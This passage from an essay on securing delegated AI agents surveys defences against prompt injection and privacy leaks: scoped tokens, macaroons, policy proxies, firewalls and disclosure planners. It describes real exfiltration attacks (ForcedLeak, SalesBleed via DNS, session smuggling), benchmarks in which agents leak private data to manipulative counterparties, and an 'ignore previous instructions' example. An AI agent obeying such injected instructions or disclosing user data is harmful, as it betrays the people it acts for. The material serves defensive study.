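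Zenity Labs has demonstrated such a crossing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that Zenity's researchers rebuilt a customer-service agent that McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, then emailed it a prompt injection. The agent replied with customer data from Salesforce. The researchers used a Salesforce test environment, so no real customer lost data, and Microsoft later confirmed that the injection no longer worked, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*.

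### The Salesforce lead-form attacks

Kolhe's main example of prompt injection is ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. The attack used text from an outsider and involved only one company's system. The security company Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) described the attack step by step.

Many companies have a web form that sends potential customers' details directly into Salesforce as sales leads. Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instructions. It looked up other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image it added to its answer. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called this a classic case of the trifecta.

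Salesforce already restricted the sites that its pages could contact, but one domain on the approved list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Salesforce took back the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. From 8 September 2025, administrators had to add every external domain their agents needed to that list, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. In August, the company had also turned on human confirmation for some agent actions, including cancelling orders, resetting passwords and finalising reservations, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*.

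These changes limited where Agentforce could send data and added human review before some actions. But the agent still read text from strangers while it had access to customer records, and researchers soon found other ways to get data out. In one attack, again through a public lead form, the agent sent the data by email, which a list of web addresses does not cover. Salesforce had patched that flaw by April 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026).

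*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Zenity then got past the list itself with an attack it named SalesBleed. The attack used the domain name system, which computers consult to find the server behind a web name. If an attacker runs the name server for a domain and the agent puts stolen data in front of that domain's name, looking up the resulting name sends the data to the attacker. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August 2026.

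*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email, without the victim clicking anything. Researchers had disclosed a similar flaw, called EchoLeak, a year earlier.

Companies should still close such exits, but each fix covers only exits that someone has found. Restricting what the agent can read is more dependable. An agent that processes a new lead usually needs access only to that lead. If Agentforce had used a credential limited to the lead it was processing, the ForcedLeak attack could have exposed little more than what the attacker had entered in the form.

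### Credentials that shrink at each hand-over

Services usually give an agent access through a token, a string that the agent attaches to its requests. OAuth, the most common standard for this, gives a token scopes, such as "read calendar", and usually an expiry time. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, as on Moltbook.

Kolhe gives an example from August 2025, when attackers obtained tokens that Drift, an AI chat agent, held for its customers' Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations in about ten days, without having to manipulate a model. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the victims, learned of the theft only on 23 August. Millward (2026) reports in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that attackers who broke into the market-intelligence company Klue in June 2026 reached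 its customers' Salesforce data in a similar way. Kolhe works at Okta, which sells identity products for agents, but the Drift theft supports the argument for better control of tokens.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a token. It also makes the agent request new tokens regularly, and the issuer can apply the principal's current limits to each one. The buying agent that closed a deal above its company's lowered limit had checked its authority only once, days earlier. With a ten-minute token, the old limit would have lasted at most ten minutes after the company lowered it.

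An issuer can also tie a token to one recipient, so a hotel that receives it cannot use it to open the guest's calendar. It can tie the token to the agent's key pair too. The token then contains a fingerprint of the public key, and each request needs a fresh signature from the private key. This would have stopped the Drift attackers only if they had not also obtained the private keys. Neither restriction stops a hijacked agent, which still has its key and sends its requests to the right service, so narrow scopes matter most in that case.

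If the travel assistant asks another agent to find free dates, it should give that agent a new token that allows only calendar reading, not its own token. It can get the new token through token exchange, an extension of OAuth, by presenting its own to an authorisation server. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for the user, so the calendar service can record who did what. Without such a step, the other agent may end up with all of the assistant's rights. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations* lists such inherited privileges among the risks of using several agents in finance.

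Token exchange needs a server that has a record of the helper's job and a service that accepts the server's tokens. One company can arrange both, but two parties with no existing relationship usually share no such server. Kolhe notes that rules such as "read-only" rarely carry over to another company's system.

### Macaroons

Macaroons let a holder narrow a credential without going back to its issuer. Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues (2014) introduced them in *Macaroons*. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

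The issuer keeps a secret key *k* and gives the credential an identifier, *id*. It computes

s₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*).

Each added condition, called a caveat, uses the previous code as its key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ).

The macaroon consists of the identifier, the list of caveats and only the latest code.

Suppose the user's payment service gives the travel assistant the right to book any hotel for up to €2,000. The assistant finds a room and negotiates the price down from €140 to €130 a night, or €390 for three nights. Before it passes the booking right to the hotel's agent, it adds three caveats.

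| Who adds it | Identifier or caveat | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Booking right 7431 | s₀ = HMAC(*k*, "booking right 7431") |
| Payment service | Any hotel | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "any hotel") |
| Payment service | At most €2,000 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €2,000") |
| Assistant | Only this hotel | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "only this hotel") |
| Assistant | At most €400 | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "at most €400") |
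| Assistant | Today only | s₅ = HMAC(s₄, "today only") |

The hotel's agent receives the identifier, the five caveats and s₅, and sends them to the payment service with a charge. The service recomputes the whole chain from *k* and compares the result with s₅. If the two match, it checks the charge against every caveat. A charge of €390 today passes, but a charge of €420, the original price, fails.

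The hotel's agent cannot remove "today only", because it would have to present s₄, and it has only s₅, from which it cannot recover s₄. Nor can it change €400 to €2,000, because it would need s₃ to recompute the rest of the chain. It can still add a caveat by using s₅ as the next key, but adding "at most €5,000" would not raise the limit, because every caveat has to hold, including the €400 one.

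This protects the user from the hotel's agent but not from a hijacked assistant, which still has s₂ and can use it to spend €2,000 at any hotel. The chain also does not stop the hotel's agent from presenting the same macaroon twice on the same day, so the payment service has to record what it has already paid under that identifier. The hotel cannot check the macaroon, because only the payment service has *k*. Both sides also need to interpret "only this hotel" in the same way.

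### Enforcement outside the model

A token may still give an agent more access than its task requires. For example, an agent with permission to read email so that it can find a hotel confirmation can also read a letter from a doctor. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) address this by putting a checkpoint between the agent and each service, an approach they call out-of-band policy enforcement. They work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a version of the system in production.

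The checkpoint is a proxy, a program that all of the agent's calls pass through. It keeps the real credential, so the agent never holds it. A connector first translates each call into a fixed form that identifies the agent, the action, the data involved and the details of the request. The proxy then permits the call, denies it or holds it for a decision by someone outside the agent. It can narrow a permitted request before sending it on. When the answer arrives, the proxy can drop records, remove fields and mask text before the model reads any of it. If the travel assistant asked for the whole inbox, for example, the proxy could return only this week's emails from the hotel, with card numbers masked.

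The data's owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may get. The agent's developer can write a second policy, which can only reduce that. If F_owner and F_agent are the sets of fields that each policy allows, the agent receives at most

F = F_owner ∩ F_agent,

the fields on both lists. For caps on the number of records, the lower number applies. Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules does not matter and that the developer's policy cannot widen the owner's, provided that certain conditions hold.

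Those conditions require trust in the proxy, the connector, the service behind them and the data's owner, although the design treats the model, its prompt and everything its tools return as untrusted. The platform must attach the agent's identity where the model cannot change it. Every relevant call must pass through the proxy, because an agent with another route to the same data escapes control. The proxy will also enforce the owner's policy even if it is too permissive.

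Millstone and colleagues tested the design on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. They gave 71 tasks to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, for a total of 3,621 trials. Some agents had no rules for handling data, some had six rules in their prompt, and some had the same prompt plus the proxy. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

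| Outcome, share of trials | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did the requested task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

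With the prompt, the agents disclosed less protected data in their answers, but the data reached the models almost as often as before. Some scenarios had more variants than others, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated the results with each scenario weighted equally, and the proxy cut failures by 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 55). They then had another model attack the agents in conversations of up to 15 turns, adapting its approach after each reply. The attacks succeeded in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and in 2 of 227 with it.

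When a second model reviewed Claude Sonnet's messages in place of the proxy, failures stayed at 58.6%, because the reviewer stepped in only after the agent had read the data or changed a record.

Redpanda's employees built both the system and the tasks, and chose tasks in which the policy usually had to intervene. Newer models might follow the prompt's rules better, which would shrink the gap. The proxy's protection depends much less on the model, so the near-zero failure rates are a good reason to put the limits in ordinary code.

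The proxy did not stop agents from inferring protected information. In four answers, an agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Another agent could search by an email field it could not see, and it learned part of the content by narrowing its searches and checking the number of matches. Setting up the proxy for existing tools also takes work, because the proxy needs a list of the fields each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared those fields. The proxy also does not secure messages between agents, so it could guard the travel assistant's inbox but not its conversation with the hotel.

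### Signed payment mandates

A payment is easier to limit than a conversation because a user can state the payee, amount and date exactly. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 payment and technology companies. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised.

In the protocol's first version, a user who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate. The hotel first signs its exact offer, including the room, dates and price. The user then reviews the offer on a trusted screen and signs it too. If a hijacked assistant later raises the price or changes the payee, the signatures no longer match. The signed offer also gives the user evidence in a dispute, which an ordinary A2A session does not.

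A user who will not be present for a purchase signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. The agent can then buy whatever meets those conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

If a user signs an intent mandate for "a hotel in Lisbon, three nights, at most €150 a night", a hijacked assistant can still book the attacker's own hotel at €150 a night. The user can prevent this by naming the hotel in the mandate, but then has to choose it before signing.

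### What the limits cost in usefulness and attention

The main objection to fine-grained limits is that they make an agent much less useful. An assistant that has to ask before every step saves its user little time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that granting permissions for one task and revoking them afterwards works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Lists of approved addresses also need upkeep. Salesforce's newer Agentforce Coworker removes web addresses by default, and an administrator has to add each outside source by hand, according to the company's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

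Millstone and colleagues' results support part of this objection, since the agents completed fewer of the requested tasks with the proxy. However, the policy was meant to deny or hold the request in 12 of the 71 tasks, and the scoring counted those as unfinished. On the other 59 tasks, the agents with the proxy completed about 73%. Safe completions more than doubled, because many of the successes without the proxy had exposed protected data or made a forbidden change. Only five tasks were meant to pass through untouched, too few to show how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

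Approval requests become less effective when they are frequent. When Salesforce switched on its confirmations, it warned customers that its service agents would ask them to confirm actions more often. People who see many such requests start to click through them, and the Forum warns that this can create an "illusion of oversight". An attacker could then get a harmful action approved by slipping one request in among many routine ones.

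Fixed limits can spare users many of these questions. If the user has already signed a limit of €150 a night, software can accept an offer of €130 and reject one of €200 without asking anyone. A person then needs to decide only on exceptions and steps that are hard to undo. Millstone and colleagues add that a rising number of approval requests should prompt a review of the policy, since the limits may no longer fit the work. Specific wording also helps, because a user can judge "pay this hotel €390 for three nights" much better than "allow the assistant to continue".

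For the Lisbon trip, that could leave two interruptions, one to approve the payment and one to approve sending the passport scan. The user can check the payment against a price and a date, but to approve the scan they have to know whether the hotel needs it and what the hotel will do with it.

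## Controlling what the agent tells the other side

Even when the travel assistant's access is limited, the hotel's agent can still ask it who is travelling, why, and how firm the dates are. The hotel needs some of this information to sell a room, so an assistant banned from disclosing anything couldn't book one. The language model therefore has to decide in every message how much to disclose.

A password is easier to protect than most facts about a traveller, because no counterparty should ever receive it. The agent may need to share those other facts with some counterparties but not others. For example, it should mention a peanut allergy to a restaurant but not to a taxi company, which doesn't need to know.

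### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) holds that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the data is about, the activity the flow is part of, the type of data, and the terms of sharing, such as a promise not to forward the data.

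If the assistant sends the passport scan, the hotel is the recipient and the guest is the subject. The terms might be that the hotel uses the scan to register the guest and then deletes it. A change in the recipient, subject or terms can make sending a scan improper. A hotel that is only quoting a price has no use for the scan yet, and a tour company that works with the hotel is a different recipient. If the assistant also attaches a companion's passport, the subject is someone who never asked the assistant to do anything. The assistant can choose what to send and to whom, but it can't enforce the terms once the hotel has a copy.

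Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), in *CONVERSE*, sort a user's data by how close it is to the task. Their groups fit the Lisbon trip as follows:

| Group | In the traveller's files | What the hotel should get |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Salary, employer, a letter from a doctor | Nothing |
| Related but private | Dates and prices of past trips, rival hotels' offers | Nothing |
| Useful only in general form | Full calendar, a child's date of birth, a knee operation | "Free on those three nights", "two adults and a child", "needs a lift" |

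The hotel also needs a few exact details, such as the name on the booking. Data that is useful only in general form is the hardest to handle, because refusing to share it and sharing it in full would both be wrong, so the assistant has to rewrite it.

### ConVerse: requests with a plausible reason

Gomaa and colleagues used these groups to build ConVerse, a benchmark of simulated conversations released in November 2025. It covers travel planning, real estate and insurance, with four invented users in each domain. Every user has a file of emails, calendar entries, financial records and medical history. The assistant receives a task, such as planning a trip within a budget, and can search the user's file. It then deals with an outside agent that has a catalogue of 158 to 184 offers. The outside agent helps with the task but also has a hidden assignment.

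In 611 cases, the assignment is to obtain a particular private fact. In another 253, it is to make the assistant act against its user's wishes, such as by cancelling an insurance policy. Each privacy attack gives an innocent-sounding reason for its request. For example, a property agent asks about a user's retirement plans and says they would help it find a home that suits an active life.

Claude Sonnet 4 generated the attacks, and the researchers refined and checked them by hand. For each attack, they recorded the exact words in the user's file that the assistant should withhold. If a general answer was appropriate, they also recorded an acceptable version. For example, the assistant could say that a home needs room for family visits, but not that a partner's parents come every month from Vancouver. GPT-5 then checked whether the withheld information appeared in the assistant's messages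 to the outside agent. It had little room for opinion because it was checking against fixed answers, although it also judged conversations in which it had played the assistant.

In the travel domain, the attack success rate, meaning the share of attacks that reached their goal, varied widely between the seven models:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the trip planned |
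|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but the table supports this only loosely. Claude Sonnet 4 planned almost as much of the trip as GPT-5, yet its leak rate was 33 percentage points lower. Grok 3 planned more of the trip than any other model but did not leak the most.

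Data closer to the task leaked more often, though the published breakdown covers only Claude Sonnet 4 in two domains. In insurance, attacks succeeded 94% of the time for data that was useful in general form, 83% for related but private data and 58% for unrelated data. In real estate, the rates were 91%, 78% and 72%. The type of data mattered less than the domain, since attacks on health data succeeded in 96% of insurance cases but only 50% of real-estate cases. The smaller groups have wide margins of error, up to 28 points for health data in real estate.

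Transcripts from the travel domain show how the facts leaked. The outside agent first recommended good places for a climbing and diving holiday. In the second or third turn, it said that a "safety assessment" required details of recent gear purchases. The assistant looked them up and reported that the user had spent €75 on climbing gear and €300 on diving equipment, along with the dates and shops. Saying that the user owned both kinds of gear would have been enough.

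### What newer models give away

Newer models have since replaced all seven of these. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 more recent agents, with no outside agent trying to extract information. Each of the 117 scenarios gave the agent the contents of six everyday apps and an ordinary request, such as sending a colleague a status update. The message had to include certain items and leave out others.

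Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Leaving out refusals, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Claude included everything the recipient needed in 81.2% of scenarios, and Gemini did so in 96.6%. GPT-5.4 had a fairly low leak rate of 32.4%, but it also refused 41.9% of the requests.

These rates don't predict how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych's search procedure favoured scenarios in which other models had leaked. The comparison between agents is more informative than the rates themselves. Some leak labels are also open to dispute. In another test, with live apps, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send Nora the remaining items. It sent all 12, including errands with a plumber and a vet. This counted as a leak, even though the request could cover the whole list.

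A leak can also cost money. In its first message, the travel assistant asked for a room at no more than €150 a night, which told the hotel the most its user would pay. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured the effect of this mistake using a simulated counterparty that follows fixed rules. If the counterparty learns the user's limit, it offers exactly that amount and won't change its offer. Liu scored each deal from 0, for a deal at the user's limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could reach. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but its average fell to 0.00 when it added one sentence stating the user's limit.

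With such a hotel, the user would pay €150 a night instead of the €130 the assistant later negotiated, or €60 more for the stay. Real counterparties may be less ruthless, and Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Still, 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) stated the limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. A code check that blocked unauthorised deals didn't prevent this in the one model tested with it, because the check didn't read the messages. The assistant could avoid the problem by asking the hotel for a price and comparing it with the limit privately. Cryptographic methods can also let two sides learn whether their limits overlap without revealing the limits themselves.

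### Does a more helpful agent have to leak more?

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, October 2026) argues that it does, at least with current systems. The study has no attacker either. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 personal facts, and 49 situations, such as writing to a landlord or a psychiatrist. Pairing each person with each of the other nine in every situation gave 4,410 dialogues. Seven open-weight models played the agent that opens the conversation, and five played the one that replies.

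One model, Qwen3-8B, identified which facts the first agent had revealed, and GPT-5 labelled whether each was proper to share in that situation. "Completeness" is the share of necessary facts that the agent passed on. "Leakage" is the share of improper facts that it gave away. In six-turn conversations, averaged over different prompts and partners, the results were:

| Model that opened the conversation | Completeness | Leakage |
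|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 27.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 40.5% | 4.0% |

The two measures rise together. Sharma and colleagues call this link "a structural feature of current agentic systems". If so, building a helpful agent that doesn't leak information would require changing how such systems work.

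The researchers' own results give reason to doubt that the link between completeness and leakage is structural. Llama 3.1 70B leaked less than either version of Qwen3 8B while passing on more of the necessary facts. When the researchers told the models to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before including a fact, leakage fell by about 61% on average but completeness stayed the same, though a structural link should have lowered it too.

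The choice of models also limits the claim. All seven come from two families, the largest has 70 billion parameters, and even the best passed on less than half of what the task required. Among the newer agents that Goel and Gurevych tested, leakage rates differed by as much as 84 percentage points between agents that completed more than 75% of tasks. In Liu's negotiations, the model that closed the most deals, Gemma 4 26B, revealed its user's limit in 2% of them, while the one that revealed it in 80% closed about half as many. The link is therefore better understood as a common tendency that better models and instructions can weaken.

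Even the low percentages in *Loose Lips*, where there is no attacker, can mean that an agent leaks several private facts. *Loose Lips* measures leaked facts as a share of all the facts the agent shouldn't disclose, whereas ConVerse measures how often an attack on one chosen fact succeeds. If 100 of a person's 147 facts are off limits to the landlord, a 4% rate means the landlord learns four of them.

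### How small risks add up

Suppose the assistant has a chance *q* of leaking something in each turn. If the turns are independent, its chance of leaking at least once in *t* turns is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*.

With a 5% chance per turn, that gives about 26% over six turns.

Turns within one conversation aren't independent, however. Sharma and colleagues found that leakage was highest in the first or second turn for almost every model and then declined, presumably because an agent introduces its user's case at the start. The largest increase they report between one-turn and six-turn conversations is threefold, for Qwen3 4B with reasoning under one prompt. Its leakage rose from about 1.6% to 4.9%, but would have reached about 9% if turns were independent. Under the same prompt, leakage rose by a factor of 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and didn't rise at all for Qwen3 8B. Limiting the number of turns would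 therefore help less than taking care with the first message.

The formula is much more accurate for separate tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of about six office and household tasks, with new emails and appointments arriving in between. Without a defence, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 10.5% of the tasks. The formula predicts at least one leak in 49% of the sequences, and 47% had one. A user can therefore expect a leak before long, even if the assistant seems reliable on any single task.

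### Instructions and filters

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the agent's prompt. Goel and Gurevych tested three such instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One told the agent to identify the recipient, and what that recipient may properly know, before writing the message. With it, leakage among the requests the agents didn't refuse fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of messages containing everything the recipient needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%, so the agents weren't just saying less.

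An instruction to preserve the user's privacy helped much less in Staab and colleagues' tests. It changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points on the three models they tested, and on Gemini 3.8 Flash the share fell. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the successful prompts contained specific questions about the recipient. The tasks also differed. Goel and Gurevych's agents wrote one message from a ready-made overview, while Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 13 tool calls per task in Staab and colleagues' tests and had to find the relevant facts itself. A specific instruction is easy to add and worth including, but the evidence for it comes mostly from short tasks.

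A filter on outgoing messages is less promising. Goel and Gurevych had another model remove private content from each draft. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that included everything the recipient needed also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it couldn't distinguish necessary details from private ones. A filter on the travel assistant's messages might remove the guest's name from the booking.

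### Giving the model only what the task needs

AirGapAgent, from 2024, restricts the data before the conversation begins. One model, the minimiser, receives the user's task and files and selects the facts that the task requires. A second model talks to the outside party and has access only to those facts. The minimiser receives nothing from the outside party, so that party cannot influence the selection.

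Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design against context hijacking, in which the outside party invents a situation that would justify sharing. In one example, the outside party told an agent booking a restaurant table that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age. A single question of this kind reduced the share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent from 94% to 45%. With the air gap, the share was 97%, though the agent was slightly less useful. If an honest party needs data outside the selection, the request goes to the user.

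The experiments used 20 invented profiles, each with 26 labelled fields, and conversations of one question and one answer. Real files are less neatly organised. In one ConVerse email, a woman tells her partner that they need two or three bedrooms because they plan to have children after the move. An estate agent needs the number of bedrooms, but a minimiser that can only pass on or withhold the whole email must either reveal the plan to have children or withhold the number of bedrooms. AirGapAgent also passes on exact values, so if the task involves a birth date, the full date enters the conversation.

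### Firewalls that generalise data

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by rewriting the data. When the assistant searches the user's files, a separate model removes private details from the results before the assistant receives them, so the assistant can't reveal those details. The separate model receives the results and a list of rules for the type of task, but not the assistant's query or any outside message. It changes a home address to "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age to "adult". It leaves dietary restrictions unchanged because restaurants need them, and removes details of past spending.

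A language model wrote the rules by comparing normal conversations with conversations that contained attacks. The travel rules are 109 lines long and let the user's budget through as a range. This protects privacy but is bad for bargaining, because the top of the range may be the user's limit.

A second firewall handles what comes in. It converts the hotel's free text into fixed fields, such as a price, a date and a room type, and ordinary code checks every value. No field exists for a claim that "our insurer requires your doctor's name", so the assistant never reads the claim. For GPT-5 in ConVerse's travel domain, the two firewalls had these effects:

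| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation attacks that succeeded | Trip planned, during privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Generalising the user's data | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Converting incoming messages | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

Converting incoming messages prevented more leaks than generalising the data, although only generalising acts on the user's files. Most leaks in these conversations evidently began with a persuasive request. Generalising is still necessary, because a fifth of the attacks succeeded without it.

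The firewalls made most models only slightly less useful. With both firewalls, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned about four points less of the trip, and Gemini 2.5 Flash planned 13 points more. Protection was weaker outside travel. Averaged over all three domains, 16.8% of privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded.

The fixed fields have another drawback that these scores may miss. If the hotel writes that its lift is out of order and no field covers lifts, the assistant will book the room for a guest who can't climb stairs. Every new kind of task also needs its own rules and fields. The evidence comes from tests on 2025 models by a team that includes two people who also worked on ConVerse, and the team derived its rules partly from ConVerse's attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the rules also protected users whose data wasn't used to write them, but a test by others on current models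 would be more convincing.

### Keeping exact values out of the conversation

A passport number can't usefully be made less specific, because the hotel needs either all of it or none of it. If ordinary code stores the number, the model still needs a way to refer to it.

The firewalls already use such a method for names that arrive from outside. If a hotel were named "ignore previous instructions", the assistant would receive only the placeholder "hotel_3", and code outside the model would put the real name back into the assistant's reply. Abdelnabi and colleagues designed this to keep hostile text away from the model and didn't test it on the user's own data.

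The same method could work in the other direction. The assistant would write "passport_1" in its message, and code would insert the number just before sending. An injected instruction could then not make the model reveal the number, because the model would never have it. It could still make the model write "passport_1" to the wrong recipient, so the code would have to check the address and the user's approval before inserting anything. Placeholders also don't help with facts that the model has to reason about, such as dates, and their names can reveal information, as when a message that mentions "medication_2" shows that the guest takes medicine.

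Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, propose keeping the most sensitive data away from agents by sending it directly between the user and the service. In their example, a user books a holiday. The assistant first asks permission to share only the dates when the user is free. It then shows the prices of the hotel, flight and taxi, and the user approves them together. The user's bank issues a token that is valid for five minutes and only for those purchases. The booking agent presents the token, the bank asks the user to confirm with a text message or fingerprint, and the payment goes through. The agents pass the token along, but neither ever has the card number.

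The proposal also adds an A2A state that pauses a task until the user consents. Louck and colleagues didn't measure how much the proposal reduces leaks or how often users would abandon a booking. The reasoning is sound for card numbers, because banks can already confirm payments in this way. For the passport, the guest could similarly upload the scan to a page on the hotel's own site. The assistant then couldn't leak the scan, but the guest would have to check that the page belongs to the real hotel, and the hotel could still misuse the scan.

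### Planning disclosures before acting

Fixed rules work best for tasks that someone anticipated. PrivacyFlow, which Staab and colleagues published in October 2026, has a planner model work out what it's proper to disclose for each new task. Before the agent acts, the planner lists every piece of data it intends to use, where the data came from, whom it concerns and who would receive it. It also estimates what each recipient already knows and could infer from the new data. For example, a hotel that learns a guest's home address and travel dates can infer when the home will be empty.

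The planner then approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user. To reduce a risk, it first tries to leave the data out, then to make it more general, then to mask it, and asks for consent only as a last resort. A separate agent carries out the approved plan.

Staab and colleagues tested this on 986 sequences with a total of 5,873 tasks. The figures below show the results without and with PrivacyFlow. Task quality is scored from 0 to 1.

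| Model | Tasks without a leak | Sequences without a leak | Average task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% → 96.6% | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% → 95.0% | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% → 93.4% | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% → 95.1% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% → 90.7% | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 |
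| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% → 94.0% | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 |

PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with a leak by between 53% and 80%. Little of the reduction for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model the researchers examined most closely, came from the agent doing less. With this model, PrivacyFlow stopped leaks in 382 tasks and caused new ones in 57. Stopping the leak made the agent fail at only 26 of the 382 tasks. The agent failed at another 214 tasks that it had managed before, mostly because the plan left out a detail the recipient needed.

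With planning, Gemini 3.8 Flash took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Planning can also take up the user's attention. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 3.1% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about a quarter and GPT-5.4 in 89%. A language model played the user and accepted most proposals, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would read so many proposals carefully.

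The software doesn't force the second agent to follow the approved plan. Code could search outgoing messages for exact values that the plan withholds, such as a passport number, but it would miss a paraphrase. In about half of the 200 failures the researchers classified, the planner itself had chosen more detail than the task needed, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode. The main tests involved no attacker, so they don't show how the planner handles hostile instructions in the emails it reads.

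Even if the planner asks before the passport scan goes out, the user still has to find out whether the hotel needs it. In the ConVerse transcripts that Gomaa and colleagues examined, outside agents repeatedly cited safety rules or insurance requirements, and the assistants never asked for evidence. The researchers suggest that assistants check such claims against sources the user trusts. The travel assistant could look up Portugal's rules on guest registration on a government website and include the answer when it asks the user.

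## Handling messages from an agent that may be hostile

A hostile agent can see which of its attempts failed and adapt the next one, whereas a poisoned web page has only one attempt, with text that an attacker wrote in advance. For example, if the assistant finds that hotels don't need a passport scan before arrival and declines to send one, the hotel's agent can give a different reason, ask for less or offer a better price. It can also give several useful answers before it makes an improper request, so that the conversation has gone well up to that point.

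### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack of this kind and named it agent session smuggling. It relies on A2A sessions being stateful, meaning that the agents retain earlier messages and later ones can build on them. Honest agents need this too. For example, a hotel's agent may have to ask whether the guests want a twin or a double room before it can quote a price.

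In the attack, the client agent sends an ordinary request. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra messages containing its own questions or instructions, and the client agent acts on them. The remote agent then returns the answer the user wanted. Users typically see only this final answer, so they have no sign of the earlier exchange.

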